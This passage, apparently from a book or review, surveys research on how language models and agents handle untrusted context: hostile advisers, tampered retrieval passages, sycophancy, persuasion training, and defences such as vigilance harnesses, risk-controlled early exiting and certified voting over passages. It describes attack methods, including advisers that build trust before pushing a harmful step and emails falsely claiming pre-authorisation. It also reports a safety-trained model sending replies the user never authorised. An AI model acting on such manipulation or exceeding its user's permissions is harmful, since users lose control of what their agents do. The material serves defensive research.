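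A theoretical study, *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025), explains how Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, can learn to discount corrupted examples. When some of the training examples carry added outliers, Mamba's attention layer learns to favour examples that resemble the query, and a second component, the gate, learns to suppress examples with outliers.

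The idea also applies to anomaly detection, where a model reads a table of supposedly normal records, such as card payments, and flags unusual new ones. If the table contains fraudulent payments, similar frauds will look normal. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) pretrained a detector on contaminated tables. The detector scored lower on contaminated tables than on clean ones, but its lead over other methods grew. *TaskBridge* (2026) compared several detectors with 0%, 3%, 5% and 7% of the records replaced by anomalies. Performance generally fell as contamination rose, and the version of TACTIC trained on contaminated tables held up best at the higher levels.

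*When Less Compute Is More* (2026) found that stopping the computation at an earlier layer could improve detection, with a larger potential gain when the table was more contaminated. Misleading records may build up in the model's representation of the query in later layers, which is another reason not to rely on depth for protection.

Most of these tests use anomalies that nobody designed to deceive the detector. *When Less Compute Is More* comes closest to testing an attack, in an experiment that plants slightly altered copies of the anomalous query in the table. Researchers can generate such contamination easily because they know the right answer for every record. To train a language model this way, a developer needs forged passages that resemble an attacker's. Results from the networks trained on mild outliers suggest that the protection may not extend much beyond the forgeries in the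 training data.

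## Experiments with language models given good and bad context

Researchers usually have no ideal answer to compare a large language model's output with, so they run the same model on the same tasks without outside context, with good context and with bad context. The runs without context estimate the model's baseline, those with good context estimate its consistency, and those with bad context give an upper bound on its robustness.

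### Six models with honest and hostile advisers

Robinson and colleagues built two other environments besides the ten pull-request tasks. One had ten tasks based on listings from online marketplaces, where the agent had to pick the best of four offers for the same kind of item and avoid a scam. The other had four tasks in which the agent followed links to find a safe download of a video-game demo, and failed if it reached a virus or ran out of moves. The listings, scams and virus sites were real, but the models saw only their text.

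The agents were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 was always the adviser and gave new advice before each decision. In one task, the item was a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro. The honest adviser recommended a car with over $35,000 of documented recent work and warned that a $40,000 convertible was suspiciously cheap. The hostile adviser praised the convertible as rust-free and half the price of the others.

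| Environment | No adviser | Honest adviser | Hostile adviser | Share of honest advisers at which listening breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 tasks) | 79% | 83% | 29% | 92% |
| Online commerce (10 tasks) | 68% | 92% | 22% | 66% |
| Code merging (10 tasks) | 67% | 98% | 41% | 45% |
| Average of the three | 71% | 91% | 31% | 67% |

On average, hostile advice cut the success rate by 40.6 points and honest advice raised it by 19.9. The last column is calculated from these rates. If fewer than 67% of advisers are honest, the average model would do better to ignore them all. An agent that decided at random whether to follow advice, with the same baseline and the same 91% success rate on good advice, would succeed 22% of the time on bad advice, so the models distinguished good advice from bad only somewhat better than chance.

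Web navigation had the worst tradeoff, possibly because the adviser had a new chance to mislead the model at every click. Honest advice hardly helped there, since the models already did well without advice.

Skill at a task did not predict resistance to bad advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and environment, the correlation between the baseline score and the score under hostile advice was 0.28, which is not statistically significant. Under hostile advice, Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 10 points in code merging but fell from 75% to zero in web navigation. But there were only four web tasks, so each is worth 25 points and comparisons between individual models mean little. The averages over six models are more reliable, but they still depend on 24 tasks and a single adviser.

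### Rating advice and acting on it

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the recommended action on a scale from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average rating was −0.47 for hostile advice and 0.54 for honest advice, and the difference was statistically significant for every model and every environment. They conclude that the models can judge advice but trust it naively.

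The ratings show that the models had useful information that they failed to act on, but naivety is not the only possible reason. The original prompts required a reply of just a letter or a number, so being asked for a rating may itself have led the models to evaluate more carefully. The prompts also presented the advice as what another player thought the agent should do, without hinting that this player might be hostile. Given the success rates above, an agent that believes over two thirds of such advisers are honest is right to listen.

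*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found a similar gap between models' ratings and their choices. Models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when they saw how both had performed and had to bet on one, they disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when it had clearly done worse.

### A harness that keeps advice away from judgement

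To make use of the ratings, Robinson and colleagues built a *vigilance harness*, a program that splits each decision into three calls to the model, each with its own context:

1. One call reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. One call rates that action, without seeing the advice, and gives a value v between −1 and 1.
3. One call chooses an action without seeing the advice or the rating.

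The adviser's arguments therefore cannot influence the rating or the model's own choice. Ordinary code then updates u, an estimate of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5. It first treats the rating as evidence in Bayes' rule:

**p = u(1 + v) / (u(1 + v) + (1 − u)(1 − v)).**

It then moves u part of the way towards p, and further when the rating is more extreme:

**new u = u + 0.5|v|(p − u).**

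The recommended action scores u, and the model's own choice scores a, a fixed estimate of the model's ability. The harness takes the action with the higher score. When the two actions differ, it follows the advice only if u is greater than a. (The paper writes λ for u, so a larger λ there means more trust, the reverse of its meaning in ski rental.)

On the first decision, the update simplifies to u = 0.5 + v|v|/4, which always lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A model with an estimated ability of 0.7 will then follow advice that conflicts with its own choice only if it rates the recommended action above 0.89. A model with an estimated ability above 0.75 cannot follow conflicting advice on the first decision, however highly it rates the recommended action.

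With *a* set to each model's estimated baseline, the harness raised the average success rate under hostile advice by 36.4 points, to 67%, but lowered the rate under honest advice by 17.2 points, to 74%. Since the models scored 71% with no adviser, the harness protected them mainly by making them ignore advice. It does better than ignoring every adviser only if more than 61% of advisers are honest, and better than the unprotected models only if fewer than 68% are. Between those two figures, it beats the better alternative by less than half a point.

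A different setting works much better when each task is a single decision. The table averages the commerce and merging tasks.

| Method | Honest adviser | Hostile adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 67% | 67% |
| Adviser, no harness | 95% | 31% |
| Harness, a = 0.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Harness, a = 0.5 | 97% | 57% |
| Harness, a = estimated ability | 78% | 65% |
| Harness, a = 0.8 | 69% | 67% |

The formula predicts the results at 0.2 and 0.8 if u resets for each task, because the harness then always follows the advice at 0.2 and never follows it at 0.8. At 0.5, it follows any recommendation with a positive rating. That simple rule beat the unprotected models with both advisers, so those models were not on the frontier for these tasks.

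The same rule did badly in web navigation, where it solved 33% of the tasks with the honest adviser and 46% with the hostile one. The models gave even correct links an average rating of only 0.05, perhaps because every page in a search for pirated games looks dangerous. Robinson and colleagues prefer the estimated ability because it balances the two kinds of advice best across all three environments.

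The experiments also tested a much simpler remedy, two sentences in the prompt saying that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it seemed correct. This warning raised the success rate under hostile advice by 18.1 points, half the harness's gain, and lowered it under honest advice by 15.6 points, nearly as much as the harness did. In code merging, it raised success under hostile advice by only 0.8 points. The warning uses fewer tokens than the harness, and it did better in a separate test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where the models' ratings of harmful moves were less accurate.

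The harness has an important advantage over Hedge because it doesn't need to see outcomes. But its protection depends on the model's ratings, and an adviser who knows this can recommend whichever wrong option the model is most likely to overrate. In tasks with several steps, the adviser can also build up trust. Three perfect ratings in a row raise u to 0.94. If the adviser then recommends a harmful step and the model rates it −0.5, u falls only to 0.91, and an agent with an ability of 0.7 still takes the step.

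Separating the reasoning from the source of pressure may help in other settings. Zuo (2026) studied medical consultations in which patients favour a particular diagnosis. Changing the prompt gave limited protection, while a system that separated the conversation from the diagnostic reasoning was more robust.

### Retrieved documents and the instruction to trust them

When a system adds retrieved documents to a prompt, it usually also tells the model how to use them. *In RAG We Trust* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how much this instruction can matter. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model compressed to four bits per weight, answered questions about well-known facts. The prompt gave it three retrieved passages and told it to answer only from them, or to reply "Not enough information" if they didn't contain the answer.

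| Context | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Three passages retrieved for the question | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model was about six points less accurate with clean retrieval than with no context, mostly because the search sometimes failed to find relevant passages. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory, but with the retrieved passages it replied that it didn't have enough information. With irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs.

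The model abstained in these cases because it followed the prompt's instruction to disregard everything it had learned in training, not because the irrelevant text confused it. The designer had in effect set the trust parameter to complete trust in the context. The runs without context needed a different instruction, to answer from the model's own knowledge, so the six-point gap does not isolate the effect of the passages.

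Whether the strict instruction is a mistake depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Clean retrieval lowered the shares of right and wrong answers by 6.1 points each. If an abstention counts as zero, retrieval is worth using whenever a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, which is plausible for a question about a drug dose but not for one in a pub quiz.

Fasolino also altered the passages after retrieval by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. Of the runs that the model got right with clean passages, 36% were no longer right with one altered passage, 54% with two and 72% with three. The last figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 52% to 92%) because the study has only 37 distinct questions.

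The model usually failed without repeating the false details. When all three passages were altered, it abstained in 63% of runs and repeated a false detail in only 15%. It repeated false names and numbers much more often than inserted negations. But an abstention did not prove that the model had detected the tampering, because in more than half of the responses that repeated a false detail, the model also declined to commit to an answer.

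### Good documents that make answers worse

Honest, well-chosen documents can also lower performance. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. It searches 87 clinical guideline documents and passes the best three passages to Gemma 4 E4B, a model with about four billion parameters. With retrieval, the model's answers to 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses contained 28% of the key facts in expert answers, compared with 33% without it. Another language model graded the answers.

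The loss grew with model size. On HealthBench, a test with scoring criteria written by physicians, retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter one. Models of about 33 billion parameters scored around 0.26 without retrieval, so the drop was more than a third of their score.

A likely reason is that the larger model could already answer more questions correctly without the passage, so a mediocre passage could correct fewer of its answers and make more of its right answers wrong. The competent agent in the pull-request example has the same problem. A retrieval system that helps a weak model may therefore harm a stronger model that replaces it.

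Better search did not solve the problem. A new search model raised the share of relevant passages on the Kenyan cases from 27% to 40%, but the share of key facts in the answers hardly moved, from 12.5% to 12.6%. (Both answer figures come from an earlier prompt that often made the model tell the nurse to see a doctor.)

The passages still strongly affected the answers to individual questions. Ren gives two versions of a question about the same pregnant patient, one describing "severe nausea" and the other using the medical term, *hyperemesis gravidarum*. The plain description retrieved a section on treatment, and the answer named several suitable drugs. The medical term retrieved a definition and a student exercise, and the answer mentioned only "an antiemetic" (any anti-nausea drug).

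An obvious remedy is to use retrieval only when it will help. Ren tested whether the similarity between a question and its passages could predict this, using 300 questions and another small model, Gemma 3n. A perfect selector would have raised the share of key facts from 30% to 35%, but the similarity score was no better than chance at separating the questions that retrieval helped from those it hurt.

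### Copying words from the context

Part of a model's response to context doesn't depend on what the context means. *Contextual entrainment* is the tendency to favour a word merely because it has already appeared. For example, putting the word "Calculator" before "The capital of Germany is" makes a model more likely to complete the sentence with "Calculator", although that completion is still very unlikely.

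Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured this in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and repeated the analysis on the Pythia family. They compared each word's logit, the score a model turns into a probability, with and without the added context. Raising a word's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected word by about 2.7.

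| Added context | Increase in the logit, smallest model | Increase in the logit, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| A random word, such as "Calculator" | 0.82 | 1.97 |

A false statement multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 16,000 in the smallest model but only 10 in the largest. A random word multiplied the odds of that word by about 2 in the smallest model and 7 in the largest. Both trends closely follow power laws. Each time the model's size doubles, the effect of false statements falls by about 20% and the effect of random words rises by about 16%.

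Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models get better both at copying patterns and at suppressing claims that conflict with what they know. A random word makes no claim, so only the copying would apply to it. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the models' internals to test it. The models are old, and none had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The false statements were bare assertions about facts the models could have learned in training, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a persuasive lie about a new pull request.

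### Stable averages and unstable answers

Newer models seem to ignore irrelevant text when judged only by their average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings, which gave no information about the answers, in front of questions from four standard benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1.

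Individual answers were much less stable. The researchers asked each question 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them, to estimate how often the model got it right in each case. *Instability* is the average size of the change in that rate per question, whether up or down. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop among the tenth of questions with the largest drops. Both figures in the table are what remains after subtracting an estimate of the changes that chance alone would produce.

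| Model, on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy without the words | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

These changes don't show up in the average because gains and losses cancel. If the made-up words lower a model's accuracy by 25 points on ten questions out of a hundred and raise it by 25 points on ten others, its average accuracy stays the same. A company that tests an agent only on averages would call it robust, even though the agent would be less accurate for a user who depends on one of the first ten questions.

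Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, Grok 4.20 and gpt-oss-120b. The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was zero. Answers were more likely to change when a model was already uncertain, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. Real web pages, unrelated earlier questions and as few as ten tokens of made-up words also caused instability.

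The tests used no visible reasoning, or as little as the model allowed. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly removed much of the instability, and asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Performance on some questions still got much worse at high reasoning effort. The instability also matters for interpreting experiments on advice, because adding any text will change some answers, whatever the text recommends.

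### Opinions from the user

A user's opinion is also untrusted advice, and developers train models partly on what people like to hear, which can lead models to overvalue it. *Sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user, is hard to measure because the user may have relevant knowledge, so moving towards their opinion can be rational.

BASIL, the method of Atwell and colleagues, separates sycophancy from other responses to an opinion by asking the model for the same probability in three ways. The first prompt gives only some evidence about an outcome. The second adds that a named person believes the outcome will happen, and the third attributes that belief to the user instead. If the model's estimate moves further for the user than for the named person, Atwell and colleagues count the extra movement as sycophancy. The questions are about how a conversation will end, whether an action is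 moral, or whether it is acceptable in a given country.

The table converts the average shifts into probabilities for a question on which the model would say 50% from the evidence alone.

| Model | After a named person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
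| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

GPT-4o mini shifted almost as much toward a stranger's opinion as toward the user's. A test without the stranger would have counted the whole ten-point shift toward the user as sycophancy, when most of it was a response to being given any opinion at all. The two small Llama models did not shift toward the stranger's opinion but shifted a lot toward the user's.

The comparison isn't perfect. A user might be better informed than a random named person, which would justify some of the extra movement. On the other hand, mentioning only one stranger's opinion can hint at what the user thinks, so the middle column may already include some sycophancy.

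Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the shifts made the models less rational, judged by the models' own probability estimates. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 50% probability before seeing the evidence, and estimates that the evidence is 80% likely if the outcome will happen and 40% likely if it won't. By Bayes' rule, it should raise the probability to 67%. If it answers 75% instead, user pressure that raises its answer to 85% moves it further from 67%, but if it answers 55%, pressure that raises its answer to 65% moves it closer.

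The experiments showed both effects. Sycophancy increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence and usually reduced it when the model had reacted too little. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test for sycophancy, since two faults can cancel. (The benchmark of 67% gives the user's opinion no weight at all, so it also counts a small, reasonable move towards the user as an error.)

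### Changing an answer after advice

It is easier to judge how much advice should influence a model if the prompt states how reliable the adviser is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London included this information in their experiments for *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B to answer 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answers. They then told it another language model's answer and accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose its answers freely.

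An ideal reasoner that disagrees with such an adviser should keep its answer if its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. The same rule applied to the agent that is right 70% of the time. The table compares this rule with Gemma's behaviour when the prompt hid Gemma's first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal confidence needed to keep the answer | Confidence at which Gemma kept its answer half the time |
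|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When a question has two possible answers, advice from an adviser who is right 50% of the time carries no information. Gemma still usually switched to the adviser's answer unless it was at least 77% confident in its own. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice changed it about 1.1 times as much.

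For example, if a reasoner is 80% confident in its answer and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63% and it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as much, to 37%, it would switch. This is a poor way to be open to advice, because a hostile adviser could change the answer just by disagreeing.

The result reversed when the prompt showed Gemma its first answer. Gemma then changed its answer in 13.1% of cases, compared with 32.5% when the first answer was hidden. With opposing advice only, the rates were 39% and 85%. Showing Gemma its first answer made it more confident in that answer, even without any advice.

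In an easier task, saying which of two numbers is even, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one. Gemma corrected it about three quarters of the time, so it was not simply copying. Still, keeping or removing the first answer crudely controls how much weight the model gives to advice. An agent that writes down its own answer before reading advice becomes harder both to mislead and to correct.

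GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. Opposing advice moved GPT-4o too far as well, but o1-preview didn't expose the probabilities needed to check whether the same was true of it. DeepSeek 7B answered the questions about as well but didn't follow the adviser's recommendations at all, so it was neither helped by good advice nor harmed by bad advice.

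## Tests of methods meant to keep the benefit and limit the harm

Many simple remedies, including the vigilance harness at its recommended setting, make a model harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. A fair test therefore needs to measure a method's results with both good and bad context and compare each with the model's results before the method was applied.

Some methods are meant to make better use of the information a model already has, and the two-world inequality limits how much they can help. Others bring in new information or restrict what a bad message can affect.

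### A limit on average harm

In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) treat the model's answer without any context as a safe baseline. They aim to let context help while keeping it from pushing accuracy more than a chosen amount below that baseline.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can read off a provisional answer after each one. Earlier research found that when a prompt contains wrongly labelled examples, accuracy often peaks at a middle layer and then falls. The method therefore stops at the first layer whose confidence in its answer reaches a threshold, considering only the second half of the layers because earlier ones often give wrong answers with high confidence. If no layer reaches the threshold, the method uses the model's answer without the context.

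The method chooses the threshold using a calibration set of questions with known answers and a mixture of helpful and harmful contexts. The loss on a question is 1 if the context turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The method uses a statistical test to look for a threshold that, with high confidence, keeps the average loss on new questions at or below ε. Here ε is a tolerated loss of accuracy, not a share of corrupted data, so at ε = 0.05, accuracy with context should be no more than five points below the baseline. The measured loss stayed within the limit for four Llama models on eight classification tasks, and for an older model, T5-Large, on a question-answering test.

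However, a small average loss can include large losses on harmful contexts. Suppose half the contexts are harmful and the helpful ones raise accuracy by 20 points. The harmful ones can then lower it by 30 points while the average loss is only five. A stricter version counts gains as zero, which would limit the loss on harmful contexts to 10 points in this example, but it also makes less use of good context. Wynn and colleagues point out that neither version guarantees anything for harmful contexts taken alone.

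In the question-answering test, the method fell back on the no-context answer for 3.0% of questions with misleading context and 0.9% of those with helpful context. When the context was misleading and the method fell back, the no-context answer was better 71% of the time. The method thus tends to fall back in the right cases, but misleading context could still influence the other 97% of answers.

The guarantee assumes that new cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration set. Many similar guarantees need only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. An attacker who writes a context after the developer has fixed the threshold breaks both assumptions, because the attacker chooses the context to be unusually harmful.

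The assumption can also fail without an attacker. If the share of harmful contexts in the example rises from 50% to 90%, the average loss rises from five points to 25. Risk control is a much weaker guarantee than robustness, but it is useful when a company knows roughly what mixture of contexts to expect, as it might with notes from its own careless staff.

### Training a model to resist and to accept

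A developer can also train the model itself to respond better to arguments. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models discuss trivia questions. The models produced several replies at each turn, so every discussion branched into a tree. The researchers scored each reply by how many right answers it and its continuations contained, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. They trained one version only on cases where the model should resist persuasion, another only on cases where it should accept it, and a third on equal numbers of both.

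The test placed each model in the middle of a discussion. In half the cases, the model had given the right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the roles were reversed.

| Llama 3.1 70B | Right after bad persuasion | Right after good persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

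The resist-only model was almost impossible to correct, and it didn't keep its right answers any more often. In a separate test, some versions of it had learned to refuse questions altogether. The tradeoff is clearer in the smaller Mistral 7B. Resist-only training raised its score against bad persuasion from 25% to 65% but cut its score with good persuasion from 66% to 22%. With balanced training, it scored 53% against bad persuasion and 59% with good persuasion.

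Balanced training improved the 70B model on both sides of the tradeoff, so the original model was not on the frontier. To find out why, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied the 8B version. They could predict with 96% accuracy whether it would change its answer, and the only significant predictors were the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. The training had apparently taught it to compare how plausible the two answers were. That works for trivia, where plausible answers tend to be true. It would help much less with the refund email, because a false claim that the department head has approved a payment is as plausible as a true one.

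The mixture of training cases also affects how much a model trusts advice. Resist-only training in effect teaches a model to treat everyone who disagrees as wrong, which improves its score on a test containing only false claims. On one such test, the untrained 70B model adopted the false claim 61% of the time, the balanced model 23% and the resist-only model 15%. The resist-only model looks best on these figures alone, but it could hardly be corrected.

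### Training a model to judge its documents

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, applied a related idea to retrieved documents. They adapted the Rescorla-Wagner model, a 1970s theory of how animals learn associations. In their version, adding a passage raises the influence of its kind of content in proportion to 1 − V, where V is the share of the language model's output that already reflects that kind. The first bad passage should therefore do more damage than the tenth. Consistent with this, adding one fake news item to twenty accurate passages lowered the quality of GPT-4o's answers by 23%.

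Their remedy, RW-Steering, trains the model to label each passage as appropriate or inappropriate and then write its answer, in one response. Because small amounts of bad material do so much damage, they added training examples with at most three bad passages. The table gives the results for a small Qwen2 model with twenty passages. The filter deletes the passages that the model labels inappropriate. Each score averages agreement with a reference answer and freedom from bad material, as judged by GPT-4o.

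| Share of bad passages | No defence | Filter | RW-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| 5% | 61.9 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 57.1 | 59.9 | 76.1 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well as RW-Steering when the share of bad passages matched the share in the training data. At other shares it did worse, sometimes worse than no training.

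The result in the bottom row is possible because a model can recognise the content of the passages. A median or a majority vote doesn't use content, and would fail long before 19 of 20 passages were bad. The bad passages in this test were private records, hate speech, fake news and false facts, all taken from existing datasets and not written to fool this model. In the terms of the two-world inequality, they were easy to tell apart from the good passages. A competent forger would write passages that were harder to distinguish.

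### Filters and safety training

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two common defences on emails that were much harder to tell apart. They created 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differed by a single clause. In one pair, about a supplier agreement, one email said that company policy had "pre-authorized" the user's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine.

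They first tested whether two of Meta's prompt-injection filters could pick out the emails that claimed authority. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen email of this kind higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect filter would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

The test is a little unfair, since the filters' makers built them to find phrases such as "ignore all instructions", and these emails contain none. Still, it shows that such filters can miss false claims of authority. Whether a claim is false depends on what the user has authorised, which a filter can't determine from the email alone.

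The second test should have been easy, because an agent knows what its user asked for. In some runs the user asked only for a summary, so the agent should have sent nothing, and in others the user asked it to reply. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist prompt injection.

| Emails that claim authority | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign |
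|---|---|---|
| Sent a reply when the user had asked for one | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Sent a reply when the user wanted only a summary | 54.0% | 88.2% |

The safety training raised unauthorised sending by 34 points. The false claim of authority wasn't the main cause, because SecAlign also replied without permission to 85.1% of the neutral emails, compared with 49.8% for the original model. No theorem makes this tradeoff unavoidable, since the user's request separated the two situations perfectly and an agent that followed it would have scored 100% and 0%.

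Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught the model to suppress particular patterns of text instead of judging what the user had allowed. The training also made the model worse at reporting attacks. On a separate set of about 4,300 injections written by people, the share flagged to the user fell from 89.8% to 54.6%. Neither model sent anything in this test, so a benchmark that counted only successful attacks would have rated them equal.

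A good score against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Fixed attacks on one email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to that assistant succeeded 96.7% of the time.

### Paying for advice and certifying it

A different approach is to follow advice only when the agent estimates that doing so can't do much harm. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) tested this in BabyAI, a simple grid world where an agent learns by trial and error to walk to a named object. A small language model can suggest the next action, but each request carries a penalty. The agent decides separately whether to ask and whether to follow the answer.

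The agent uses a *certificate* to decide whether to follow the advice. It estimates a range for the value of every action, and it may take the suggested action only if that action's lower bound is within a set tolerance of the highest upper bound for any action. Suppose the suggested action is worth between 0.6 and 0.8, no action can be worth more than 0.85, and the tolerance is 0.3. The gap is 0.25, so the agent may take the suggestion. If the ranges are right, a suggestion that passes this test is worse than the best action by no more than the tolerance.

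The certificate did not screen advice well. It accepted about 65% of correct suggestions and 47% of corrupted ones, so its rates of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting advice add up to 82%, compared with 100% for a coin flip. When half of all advice was corrupted, switching the certificate off slightly raised the agent's average reward, because the certificate blocked about a third of the correct suggestions.

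The agent predicts how much the adviser's answer would improve its reward, subtracts a margin of error, and asks only if the result exceeds the penalty for asking. The table shows the average reward with a 1.5-billion-parameter adviser and the total number of requests over 60 attempts.

| Policy | Reward, first task | Requests | Reward, second task | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
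| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Ask with a calibrated margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |
| Ask with the proved margin | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |

The adviser was poor, so asking at every step did harm. When the agent asked only rarely, the advice helped on the first task and made no significant difference on the second. The theorem requires such a wide margin that asking never looks worthwhile, so the agent stays at its baseline. The useful version uses a narrower margin, which the theorem doesn't cover.

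That narrower margin is another example of a guarantee that holds on average but fails in a subset of cases. It contained the true error in 97% of all held-out cases, above the target of 90%, but in only 47% of the cases where asking looked worthwhile. A separate margin for those cases raised the figure to 85%.

Shihab and colleagues acknowledge all this, and also found that asking for advice on a fixed early schedule, with the same number of requests, worked about as well as using their predictions. The benefit came from taking a small amount of advice early, and the experiments don't show that the agent could detect when it needed help.

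### Voting over passages

Guarantees are easier to obtain when there are several sources. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called RobustRAG. A model answers a question ten times, each time from a single retrieved passage, or says that it doesn't know. Ordinary code then counts the words in the answers and discards rare ones. The model writes its final answer from the remaining words, without seeing the passages again.

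If all ten passages produce an answer, a word must appear in at least two of the answers to be kept. One forged passage therefore can't introduce a word on its own. It can only supply the second appearance of a word that is in exactly one honest answer. But when at least half the passages yield "I don't know", one appearance is enough, so a word that appears only in the forged passage's answer can be kept.

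A forged passage has so few possible effects that a computer can check them all. If the final answer is right in every case, it is *certified*, meaning that no text in the forged passage can make it wrong. The table shows results for Mistral 7B on 100 questions about recent news, with at most one forged passage in ten.

| Method | No attack | Injected instruction | False passage | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
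| No retrieval | 8% | – | – | – |
| Ordinary retrieval | 69% | 5% | 16% | – |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 72% | 72% | 38% |

RobustRAG's worst-case accuracy on these questions lies between 38%, the certified minimum, and 72%, its accuracy under the two attacks. Even 38% is far above the 8% the model scores alone, so using ten passages with at most one forgery beats the baseline whatever the forger writes. A model that listens to a single adviser always risks scoring below its baseline.

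The guarantee weakens as the number of forgeries grows and disappears when five of the ten are forged, as the theory of breakdown points predicts. It also does not cover how the forgeries got into the search results.

Reading the passages in small groups instead of one by one gives the model more information at once, but it also lets one forged passage spoil a whole group. In another version of the method, reading passages one by one lowered accuracy on honest passages by 7 points. Groups of three removed that loss but also lowered the certified share, so the group size sets how much trust is placed in the passages.

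Reading passages separately seriously hurts performance when a question needs facts from two of them. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared several later methods on Natural Questions, a set of ordinary search queries, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining documents. For the results in the table, Llama 3.1 8B received ten passages. Under attack, one was a forgery designed to rank highly and support a wrong answer.

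| Method | Natural Questions, clean | Under attack | HotpotQA, clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78% | 56% | 76% | 43% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 55% | 64% |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 80% | 71% | 67% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 68% | 61% | 60% |

(RobustRAG can't really be better under attack than without one. Each test used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.)

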